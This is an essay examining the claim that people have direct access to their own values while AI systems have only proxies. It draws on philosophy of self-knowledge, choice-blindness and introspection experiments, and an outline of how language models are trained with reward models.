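# Do Humans Have Direct Access to Their Own Values, While AI Systems Have Only Proxies?

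## The claim and four things it could mean

The asymmetry claim is that people have direct access to their own values, while AI systems have only representations of values. It comes up in discussions of AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, and in arguments over whether a chatbot could be good or only sound good. M. J. Crockett argues in *What AI Can't Know* (2026) that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational and that nobody can program compassion. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that living things have inherent values because they must keep themselves alive, and that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have only preferences they acquired.

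The opposing view is that people are in much the same position as AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), hold that each person has an internal "map" of their own values and updates it as evidence comes in. They start from common remarks, such as when people say they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it "pretty meh". If such remarks are literally true, people have beliefs about their values, and those beliefs can be wrong. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, goes further and proposes that human values are themselves mental representations of a certain kind.

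### Crockett's version

Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, wrote the essay for the Buddhist magazine *Lion's Roar*. It opens with a chatbot's ordination as a Zen priest and with Buddhist teachers who hire AI companies to build digital avatars of themselves. Crockett acknowledges the appeal of an AI teacher, which could quote any sutra at any hour and has no bodily temptations, while people are forgetful and rash. Crockett contrasts this with an afternoon spent under some aspens with their own teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax's heart surgery, and remarks that "you can’t lie in the grass with a chatbot".

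The term "embodied" has a technical history in embodied cognition, a research programme in psychology, philosophy and robotics. Its members hold, according to Dove (2021) in *Embodied Cognition*, that the body and its interactions with the environment "constitute or contribute to cognition". The choice of verb matters. If a body contributes to moral understanding, a system without one lacks a useful route to it but might find another. If having a body is part of what moral understanding consists in, a system without one cannot have that understanding at all.

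*How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports a related argument that Crockett made in a keynote talk at the University of Pennsylvania. Psychologists often study people through computerised tasks that Crockett calls DEAD (decontextualised, engineered, anonymised and disembodied). To study generosity, for instance, they give a participant $10 and ask whether the participant wants to share any of it with an anonymous stranger. Crockett thinks this captures a "narrow sliver" of human generosity. AI models can match people on batteries of such tasks with remarkable accuracy, but Crockett denies that showing this amounts to capturing human cognition. The argument challenges one way of showing that AI systems are like people, but leaves open what a better test would find.

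Neither Crockett nor Heylighen claims that people can tell what they care about just by looking inward, so anyone who interprets the asymmetry claim that way is defending a stronger view than theirs. Crockett describes first encountering Buddhist teaching as discovering that there were no "perfect right answers", and describes goodness as a practice that never ends. Heylighen approaches the subject very differently but similarly concedes that most human values are implicit, so people rely on them in decisions without being aware of it.

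### Values, preferences, proxies and representations

Take a lawyer who has thought of herself as ambitious since school. She accepts the late cases, skips holidays and makes partner at forty. She feels little afterward, and a year later tells a friend she had only thought she wanted this.

A value is a lasting standard that an agent uses to rank options and judge outcomes, unlike a passing want, such as wanting a cigarette or wanting a meeting to end. The lawyer's values include whatever standard the partnership failed to meet, though she may be unable to name it. It may be independence, or work that helps someone.

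A preference is a ranking of particular options. In economics, as Sotala explains, it is treated as a black box that takes in the state of the agent and the world and outputs a choice. He thinks this is too thin a definition of value. One of his examples is a children's task called Less Is More, in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, although they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Another example is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it, a conflict that a single ranking can't represent.

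Bare preferences also give no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, without limit. After the airplane arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala argues that this was reasonable because the owners lost little that they cared about and everyone gained air travel, but that we can see this only if we know why owners wanted the old rule. In the lawyer's case, a complete record of her choices would put career at the top. The record would accurately describe her preferences but mislead anyone who wanted to know what would make her life go well by her own standards.

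A proxy is something an agent measures, feels or pursues in place of something else, and the two usually but not always agree. The lawyer pursued promotion as a proxy for respect and interesting work, which often come with it but in her case did not. Machines pick up proxies too. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who investigated an image classifier's suspiciously good results and found that it was sorting the pictures by how long each file took to open.

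A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can therefore be wrong about it. The lawyer's belief that she was ambitious was a representation. Her promotion was a proxy but not a representation, because a job title is not an internal state and is not about her values. A representation can also serve as a proxy, as the lawyer's belief did whenever she relied on it to make a choice instead of noticing how her weeks were going.

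The lawyer may have been wrong about her values, or her values may have changed. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the follow-up to Wentworth and Lorell's essay, has an example that helps distinguish the two. Someone believes they value power even at some cost to others, but when the moment comes they are more squeamish about stepping on people than they expected. If they would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, their values stayed the same and only their belief about them changed. Ageing and having children, by contrast, may change the values themselves. The distinction is hard to apply to the lawyer because nobody can go back and see how she would have reacted to the partnership at twenty-five.

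### How a language model learns, and where the proxies are

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to act as an assistant. It begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage the model receives human-written text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the word that did come next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over billions of texts. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, lists the raw material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In the second stage people compare answers that the model has produced and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict those marks. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a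 rater will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A pulls ahead. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. There are variants. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), in a 2026 research brief, describes training on preferences that another language model generates in place of human ones, and also direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model on the comparisons themselves.

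Some developers write values down as well. The Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution* discusses the 84-page document in which Anthropic sets out its hope that its model Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to relying on text in this way because a string of words does not fix how the values in it relate to one another. Suppose a student asks an AI system for help. Direct answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the concepts without giving the answers might balance the two. An instruction to be helpful does not specify which of these the system should do.

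AI training relies on proxies at nearly every step. What people write stands in for what they think, though people write what they are willing to have others read. A rater's choice between two answers stands in for what the rater values, and the reward model's score stands in for that choice. Where a second AI system does the judging, its verdict stands in for a person's. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that specifications can create a feedback loop. When developers draw them from long conversations between users and AI systems, it gets hard to tell what users would have asked for on their own from what they accepted at the model's suggestion.

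Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less accurate once people start aiming at it. Heylighen gives the example of teachers who teach to the test, which makes the scores a poorer guide to what pupils understand. The problem requires both a gap between the measure and what matters, and a person or training process optimizing hard for the measure. A proxy that nobody optimizes for can work well for years. The law applies to people at least as much as to machines. Social scientists had noticed the effect in schools and offices, so reliance on proxies cannot by itself be what separates AI systems from humans.

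### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the asymmetry claim usually stays implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. AI systems learn values from data and feedback.
2. What they learn in this way is only a representation of values.
3. People do not reach their values through representations.
4. So only people are in contact with values.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but "learn values" can mean two things. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish learning, in which feedback changes a system's behaviour, from learning *about* something, in which the system builds an internal picture of that thing and corrects it against evidence. A model that has read a million letters of condolence could have learned about what mourners value. If raters mark a model down for callous answers, it learns to give fewer of them, whether or not it has an internal picture of anything.

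This matters for the word "only" in the second premise. It is easy to accept that a trained model contains representations of what people value, but harder to show that it contains nothing else, because feedback changes the model's behavior, and a change in behavior is not itself a representation. A defender of the premise needs some reason, beyond the fact that the system learned from data, to think that the changed behavior expresses no value of the system's own. Heylighen offers one from biology.

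The third premise is ambiguous in another way. Sotala seems to deny it outright, since he takes values to be concepts that group rewarding situations together and carry a good or bad feeling. But these concepts represent situations as good or bad. It does not follow that having a value also requires a representation of the value itself, such as the belief "I value independence". Wentworth and Lorell's inner map represents the values themselves. A defender of the asymmetry claim could agree with Sotala that human valuing depends on representations of the world, and still insist that nobody has to consult a map of their values to be moved by them. Some philosophers resist even the claim that valuing depends on such representations. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that it is incomplete to identify a person's values with the brain's representations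 of how useful an action is or how rewarding an outcome is.

The step to the conclusion needs an unstated premise, that nobody is in contact with a thing they reach through a representation. That premise is too strong as a general rule. A person sees a tree by way of states in the visual system that can misfire, but few would say that the person is therefore not in contact with the tree. So "contact" has to mean something more specific than the absence of representations.

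### Four kinds of contact

It could mean *possession*, in the sense that the values are the agent's own and drive its choices, whether or not it can describe them. The lawyer possessed the standard that her partnership failed to meet, even during all the years when she would have denied it. Similarly, a patient with high blood pressure has the condition itself, while the doctor has a reading from a gauge. In that sense the patient's relation to the condition is more direct, even if the patient is the last to find out about it.

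The claim could also mean *self-knowledge*, where the agent knows what it values without inferring it from evidence. The lawyer's case counts against this reading, and the patient needs the gauge as much as the doctor does. A defender can fairly reply that the lawyer's mistake is memorable because it is unusual. A father who says he cares about his daughter knows this without reviewing his conduct over the past year. If most cases are like his, a few mistakes like the lawyer's do not refute the view, just as optical illusions do not show that people cannot see.

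*Felt contact* means that feelings present things as good or bad without any inference in between. They present the partnership or the spoiled milk this way, rather than a fact about oneself. The lawyer's flat first morning as a partner looks like an example. It could be described as the moment when she finally encountered what she cared about, or as evidence she had to interpret, since three months of bad sleep might have felt much the same. When the two sides disagree about feelings, they are roughly disagreeing about which of these descriptions is right.

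The last candidate is *grounding*, meaning that the agent's value concepts are connected to what they are about, and not only to other symbols. For a person, the word "cruel" connects with bruises and winces. For a system that has processed only text, it may connect only with more words. This worry is about what the system's concepts mean, and a grounded concept doesn't guarantee anything else. A torturer's concept of cruelty is about as well grounded as a concept can be, but the torturer has no standard that counts against cruelty.

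Suppose "contact" keeps one meaning throughout the argument. If it means possession, the third premise is nearly trivial, since nobody has to represent a value to have it. But the second premise then becomes a claim about the internal workings of AI systems, namely that nothing training puts into them drives their outputs the way a value drives a choice. If it means self-knowledge, the second premise matters less and the argument depends mainly on the third, on which the examples of the lawyer and the father point to opposite conclusions. If it means felt contact, a defender has to show both that human feelings arrive without inference and that AI systems have no counterpart to them. If it means grounding, the third premise can't be that people do without representations, because on most accounts human concepts are representations too. It has to be reworded to claim that human representations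 are anchored in the world and an AI system's are not.

Each of these is a real argument, and someone could accept one and reject another. But the argument fails if its premises rely on different meanings. The second premise is plausible as a point about grounding, because a model trained on text has mostly been exposed to words alongside other words. The third is plausible as a point about possession, because people simply have their values. Together, though, they show only that AI systems lack one thing and people have another. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that only the patient knows what their blood pressure is, because the doctor has only a number for it and the patient doesn't have blood pressure by way of numbers.

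Heylighen's paper combines several of these meanings. Within a few lines he writes that a language model's values remain "symbolic descriptions", which is a point about grounding, and that no inner drive stands behind them, which is a point about possession. He then denies that such systems can feel. He gives reasons for each claim, so this is a cumulative case rather than a play on words. But the claims are separate, and in principle one could be true of an AI system while another is false.

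### Whose values?

The word "contact" is ambiguous, and so is "values", because the claim leaves out whose values the person and the machine are supposed to be in contact with.

| | Own values | Other people's values |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Standards that drive the person's choices, plus beliefs about those standards, which may be mistaken | A model that draws on what others say and do, on a common culture, and on the guess that others resemble oneself |
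| An AI system | Whatever standards training has left in the system that drive its outputs; people dispute whether these are values | A model that draws on human text, raters' choices and written principles |

People who make this claim usually compare a person's relation to their own values with an AI system's model of someone else's. But people also rely on models of other people's values. A husband infers what his wife values from what she says and does, and he can still get it badly wrong after thirty years. A fair comparison would be between a person's relation to their own values and an AI system's relation to whatever values it has, or between a person's understanding of other people's values and an AI system's understanding of them.

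It is easier to compare how well each understands other people, since both plainly have some kind of model of them. Reblitz-Richardson earlier trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as their input, to tell moral from neutral content, and the probes succeeded from the earliest layer of OLMo-2. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) continues this work by examining whether different moral frameworks correspond to different directions in that activity. Such results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers. They also can't show which of the two understands people better, since nobody probes a husband this way. The husband can ask himself what he would want in her place, with a body and an upbringing something like hers, which the model may be unable to do.

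Understanding people's values is also different from sharing them. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes very accurately without caring about them. An AI system with an excellent model of human values could be like the con artist, or it could be indifferent to those values, or training could have turned part of the model into a standard that the system acts on.

The remaining comparison is between each agent and its own values, and it is unclear what would count as an AI's own values. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable standpoint of their own, which suggests that there may be nothing to compare. Sarah Hubbard described a contrary result in an interview with Harvard's Ash Center. When the models in Hubbard's study faced a dilemma between two important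 values, they called the decision difficult but almost always chose the same answer, so something was ranking the options quite firmly. An actor can speak for a dozen characters and still have values, and a vending machine can give the same output every time without having any, so neither finding alone tells us much about whether a model has values of its own.

Defenders of the asymmetry claim have a good answer to the charge of unfair comparison. They can say that AI systems have no values of their own, so a system's model of people's values is the only thing to compare with a human's own values. Heylighen takes this position, holding that the goals come from the users and the system serves them. The answer is consistent, but it makes the claim depend entirely on AI systems having no values of their own, and his definitions make that harder to defend. He defines values as "systematic preferences"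 and allows that AI systems have implicit values, in the sense of preferring some reactions to others. On his account, then, they must lack whatever the word "inherent" adds, and he has to show that a preference acquired in training could never come to drive a system in the way that thirst drives an animal to water.

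## Whether people know their own values by looking inward

A father who says he cares about his daughter seems to know this without reviewing how he has treated her. If people generally know their values this way, the asymmetry claim, read as a claim about self-knowledge, is right about people, whatever is true of AI systems. Philosophers call this privileged access. Carruthers (2011) writes in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* that philosophers usually assume people learn about their own thoughts in a way that nobody else could use, even in principle. This assumption is stronger than the claim that people are usually right about themselves, which could be true simply because they are always there to observe their own behavior.

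### Answering by looking outward

Some of the best defences of privileged access do not require people to look inward. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people seldom inspect their minds to find out what they believe. If someone is asked whether they think there will be a third world war, they will think about armies and treaties, just as they would if asked simply whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because people look through the question about their mind to a question about the world.

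Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), turns the idea into rules. The rule for belief is "if p, believe that you believe that p." This rule can hardly go wrong, even though it looks like a terrible inference because most facts about the world have nothing to do with what anyone believes. To follow it, a person has to take p to be true, and taking p to be true is believing it. The rule for desire is roughly "if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it." A woman choosing between a film and a walk thinks about the reviews and the weather, concludes that the walk would be better, and so learns that she wants to walk. This rule is less safe, because a depressed person may see that an evening with friends would be good and still not want to go. Byrne accepts such exceptions and holds that the rule is reliable enough to give knowledge.

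To apply this method to values, a person asks what is worth wanting over the long run. The father thinks about his daughter, not himself, and the answer comes at once. The lawyer could have used the same method at thirty. She would have thought about the partnership's standing and interesting cases and concluded that it was worth having. She would have correctly identified what she judged worthwhile, but she could not have learned this way whether her judgement matched the standard by which she would later find the partnership empty.

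Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a different reason for thinking that people have special authority about their own values. It argues that people partly settle what they think and want by making up their minds, rather than just finding it out. Suppose a man asks a friend whether she will stand by him in a lawsuit. She could estimate the odds from her history of loyalty, but he would be right to feel that she had misunderstood the question. He wants her to decide, and once she has decided, she knows the answer without having observed anything.

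Moran contrasts this with a patient who comes to accept, from her analyst's evidence and her own, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. When she considers whether the parent did abandon her, she may think the answer is no. She then knows about her anger roughly as the analyst does, from evidence. The anger is hers and may drive much of what she does, but she can't tell that she is angry by considering whether she has reason to be. On Moran's view, a person's special authority covers the attitudes that respond to their reasons, and this anger does not. His account therefore allows that people may be ignorant of much of what moves them.

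### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers thinks people have no special method for knowing their own minds. On his theory, a single faculty, which psychologists call mindreading, gives people all their knowledge of beliefs, desires and intentions, whether their own or someone else's. People use it when they see a neighbour pick up an umbrella and conclude that she expects rain. It works only from sensory material, which in one's own case includes inner speech, mental images, bodily feelings and visible behaviour. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares this view with three rivals, all of which allow that people can introspect their beliefs, desires and intentions.

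People don't feel as if they are interpreting anything, which seems to count against Carruthers's view. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) summarises his answer, which is that the process is "swift and unconscious". The father hears himself think "of course I do", feels a pang at the idea of her falling ill, and concludes that he cares about her without noticing that he has drawn a conclusion. He is right, and he may well count as knowing it, but he has inferred it from evidence.

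A review of Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes him as the heir of Gilbert Ryle. Ryle wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves in the same way, in principle, as they find out about others. He allowed that they have more data on themselves, so they can know more. The theory is therefore compatible with people knowing themselves well, but it implies that misleading cues will sometimes lead them to wrong answers, much as they would mislead an outsider, and that those answers will feel just as direct as right ones.

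Schwitzgebel goes further. He thinks people misjudge their current experience as well as their motives, even when they are calm and attentive. His main example in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) is emotion. His wife says he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He reflects sincerely, finds no anger, and tells her so. He thinks he is usually wrong at such times, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He also suspects that most people know little about what brings them pleasure, and asks whether readers really enjoy Christmas, or are happier weeding than at a restaurant with their family.

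The dishes example assumes that the wife is right. Her evidence is her husband's face, and a face can show irritation that the person doesn't consciously feel. Schwitzgebel considers this reply and asks whether it is plausible every time. He concedes that some judgements about experience are hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that a bright red object in good light looks red. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, examines five experimental arguments and finds that none establishes that introspection is unreliable. The doubts about pleasure matter most for values, because anyone who infers their values from what they enjoy has to know what they enjoy.

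### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

The most famous experiments ask people to explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly. In a companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people, the choices again leaned to the right.

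Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people name a plausible cause for their choices rather than observing the actual one. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named things in various categories. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and on average such pairs doubled the share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. When students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings, but the ratings showed no such effect.

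Nisbett and Wilson's sample was not neutral, because they say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants' reports. The stockings study also provides little evidence about whether people know what they prefer. The shoppers knew which pair they had picked but not why, and the researchers themselves could see the effect of position only by counting choices across dozens of people. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

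Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment, by Bem and McConnell, that bears more closely on values. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held the same opinion then, whereas a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. The lawyer may therefore be unable to tell from memory whether her values changed or she was wrong about them all along, because what she remembers caring about may just be what she cares about today.

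### Choice blindness

The stockings study shows errors across a group but doesn't prove that any particular shopper was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect such errors in individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting every later sign of suspicion.

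Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features found only in the face they hadn't picked, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few explanations fit the original face, as when someone praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The first choice therefore still had some influence on what people said.

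Later face studies found similar effects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), conducted in Singapore, reported an immediate detection rate of 16.9%. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 participants detected 34% of the swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones, including later detections. People can also reject an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) made it appear that participants had reached that outcome through the wrong movement, which led participants to reject it with great confidence. The participants seem to have relied more on what their hand had done than on which face they liked.

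Few people have lasting standards for judging strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, such as the claim that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned over the first page, a slip of paper carrying original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so a person who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it.

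The experimenter then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, including two that the slip had reversed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, so these were not mostly lukewarm opinions near the middle.

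The results seem to count against privileged access, though more against some versions of it than others. When a person sees her own tick of agreement beside "surveillance ought to be permitted" and the experimenter asks, "so you do agree?", she answers as Evans described, by thinking about terrorism and e-mail. There are many arguments on either side, and she gives some of them. The experiment is therefore compatible with transparency as an account of how people answer such questions. But it undermines the assumption that a person who thinks about the issue again will reach the same answer, whichever side she believes she started on.

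Detection rates were even lower in election studies. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions during a Swedish general election, and participants caught no more than 22% of the changes. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, approached 136 people at the first presidential debate of 2016 and on the streets of New York. The researchers asked them to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on various traits, then secretly moved most of the answers towards the middle. When asked to explain the altered answers, 94% of participants accepted them as their own.

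The effects can also last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the result. Participants in the study with better analytical skills made more corrections, but those more involved in politics did not. In the Singapore study, by contrast, changes in preference for faces lasted minutes rather than days. One likely reason is that people don't give many arguments for preferring a face.

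### Did people really not notice?

All these studies count a swap as undetected when the participant doesn't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. They ran two computerised experiments with 64 people in all, one using colour photographs and the other black-and-white faces. They measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the altered pairs.

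People's pupils widened on altered trials whether or not they had complained. Of the 206 swaps that people had let pass, they correctly picked out 135 afterwards, or about 65%. The rate differed between the experiments, with 115 of 138 picked out for the photographs but 20 of 68 for the faces. Many people who had said nothing explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the false outcomes were part of the experiment. Some had changed their minds because they found the pictures about equally good.

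This weakens the face studies considerably, since a person who notices a swap and plays along isn't ignorant of their own choice. Its effect on the moral surveys is less clear. Grassi and colleagues tested only computer tasks. They acknowledge that people may stay silent for different reasons when an experimenter is using sleight of hand, but they see no reason why silent detection should be confined to computers. Hall and colleagues, however, debriefed their participants in the park with increasingly pointed questions and found them surprised. Silent detection also fits poorly with attitudes that remain shifted a week later, because someone who knew that the answer wasn't theirs had little reason to adopt it. Grassi and colleagues attribute changes of this kind to people changing their minds and then forgetting what they first thought, which would still mean that people remember their own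 earlier opinions poorly.

### Whether the errors reach deep values

A defender of privileged access can accept most of this but reply that it shows errors only about reasons and weak preferences. Nobody, for example, has tricked a father into explaining why he doesn't love his daughter. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) supports the reply. It found overall detection rates like those in Sweden, but it was almost impossible to fool people about statements they felt very strongly about. Grassi and colleagues cite a questionnaire about people's own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam, on which participants caught nearly every change.

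Other results fit the reply less well. In the moral survey, people noticed more reversals of strongly held views, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said that their moral opinions were strong in general detected no more reversals than others. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found no real difference in immediate detection among 87 adolescents between choices that mattered more to them personally (11.1%) and choices that mattered less (9.5%).

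A changed survey answer doesn't necessarily show that someone is wrong about her values. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can argue sincerely for or against reading people's e-mail. If a trick leads her to switch sides, she may still have both values and know that she has them, but lack a settled view of how they balance in this case. The results for general principles are harder for a defender of direct access to explain. One principle said that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, which is itself a ranking of values, yet people caught reversals of such principles no more often than reversals on the news issues (44% against 50%). Those who missed a reversal either had no lasting standard and made up a rating, or had one and argued against it without noticing. The first possibility seems likelier for most of them. If so, they were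 mistaken in thinking they had a standard to report, and people may make the same mistake about many of the values they list when asked. Moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it, raises similar doubts about the reasons they give.

### Knowing what one weighs and knowing what one will enjoy

The best recent evidence in favour of self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, including Crockett, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. Each option was described by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers inferred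 the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, then calculated the correlation between each person's reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies on homes and 0.57 in the one on films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the figure for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. People were less accurate about which mental shortcuts they had used, if any. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

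To test whether people were inferring the weights from their own choices, the researchers showed those choices to other participants and paid them for accuracy. These observers did worse, with average correlations about 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people know something about how they choose that attentive observers of the same choices don't. That counts against the strongest sceptical reading of Nisbett and Wilson. It doesn't refute Carruthers, who can reply that the choosers repeatedly heard themselves think things like "that kitchen is awful" and the observers didn't. Morris and colleagues say that their results don't prove direct introspection. They also warn that real choices don't come with a list of attributes, and that people may be less aware of what sways them without one.

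Even a perfect score would not have helped the lawyer, who could have reported accurately at thirty that she put career first. She was wrong about how she would feel when she got what she wanted. Psychologists study this kind of mistake in research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. In the best-known example, Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. They expected to be much less happy if they were denied tenure than if they got it. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision were about equally happy in both cases.

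Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from mismatched questions. Researchers often ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask how they feel in general, when the event is no longer on their minds. People do noticeably better when the questions match. Gilbert and his collaborator Wilson defended the original finding, and the size of the error remains in dispute. A wrong forecast is not necessarily a mistake about values, however. A scholar who gets over losing tenure within two years may have valued it just as much as she thought, and adapted. The forecasts bear on self-knowledge only if feelings are evidence of what a person values.

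### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell think that they are. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* discusses two puzzles. The first is how people could learn about their values, as remarks like the lawyer's suggest they do. Learning requires evidence, but facts about the world don't seem to be evidence about values, since an agent could in principle pursue any goal whatever the world was like. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". The second puzzle is how values relate to reward, the bodily signal that makes some experiences attractive and others repellent. The two are clearly connected, but they aren't the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell's answer to both puzzles is that reward is the evidence from which people learn what they value.

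Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The diner enjoys it and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers the estimate of how good they are. Next, someone says that they are very healthy. The diner feels no pleasure at this but already believes that health is valuable, and so raises the estimate again. An ordinary fact has changed a belief about value without any new reward.

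Finally, the diner considers the disgust itself. People have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce disgust whether or not eating larvae goes against the diner's values. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence that it does. Statisticians call this explaining away, where evidence gives less support to one possible cause once another accounts for it. For example, a sneeze is much weaker evidence of a cold when the room is full of pollen.

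Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the diner starts out 20% confident that eating larvae goes against their values. They assume that disgust is certain if it does, and has a one in ten chance of occurring if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, feeling disgust should raise their confidence to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

Then they remember the aversion, and realise that they would have felt disgust eight times in ten even if nothing they valued was at stake. The figure becomes

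0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

The diner's disgust may be as strong as before, but it is now almost no evidence of their values, and they can decide to override it.

If the lawyer had slept badly, her flat first morning as a partner would be weaker evidence about what she values. On this account, reward is a proxy for values. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, people rely on proxies even for their own values, and the self-knowledge reading fails in the cases where people most want to know what they care about.

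It is hard to say what the evidence is evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell describe a person's values as "a high-level cognitive structure" inside the mind. They treat choices, momentary bliss or dopamine, and what people say they prefer, which can be mistaken, as only proxies for those values. This gives a rough idea of where to look, but they don't explain what makes one structure in a person's head their values and another a mere reflex.

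The diner's last step depends on that distinction. The diner discounts disgust at insects on the grounds that it is built in. But the pleasure of fat and salt is also built in, and the diner counted it as evidence from the first bite, so being built in can't be what disqualifies a signal. The difference is that the diner, on reflection, doesn't endorse the disgust. If endorsement is only more evidence about a structure that exists independently of it, the account needs some other way to tell when the diner has endorsed the wrong thing. If endorsement helps determine what the diner's values are, then the diner is partly making up their mind, as Moran said, and the process isn't only one of discovery.

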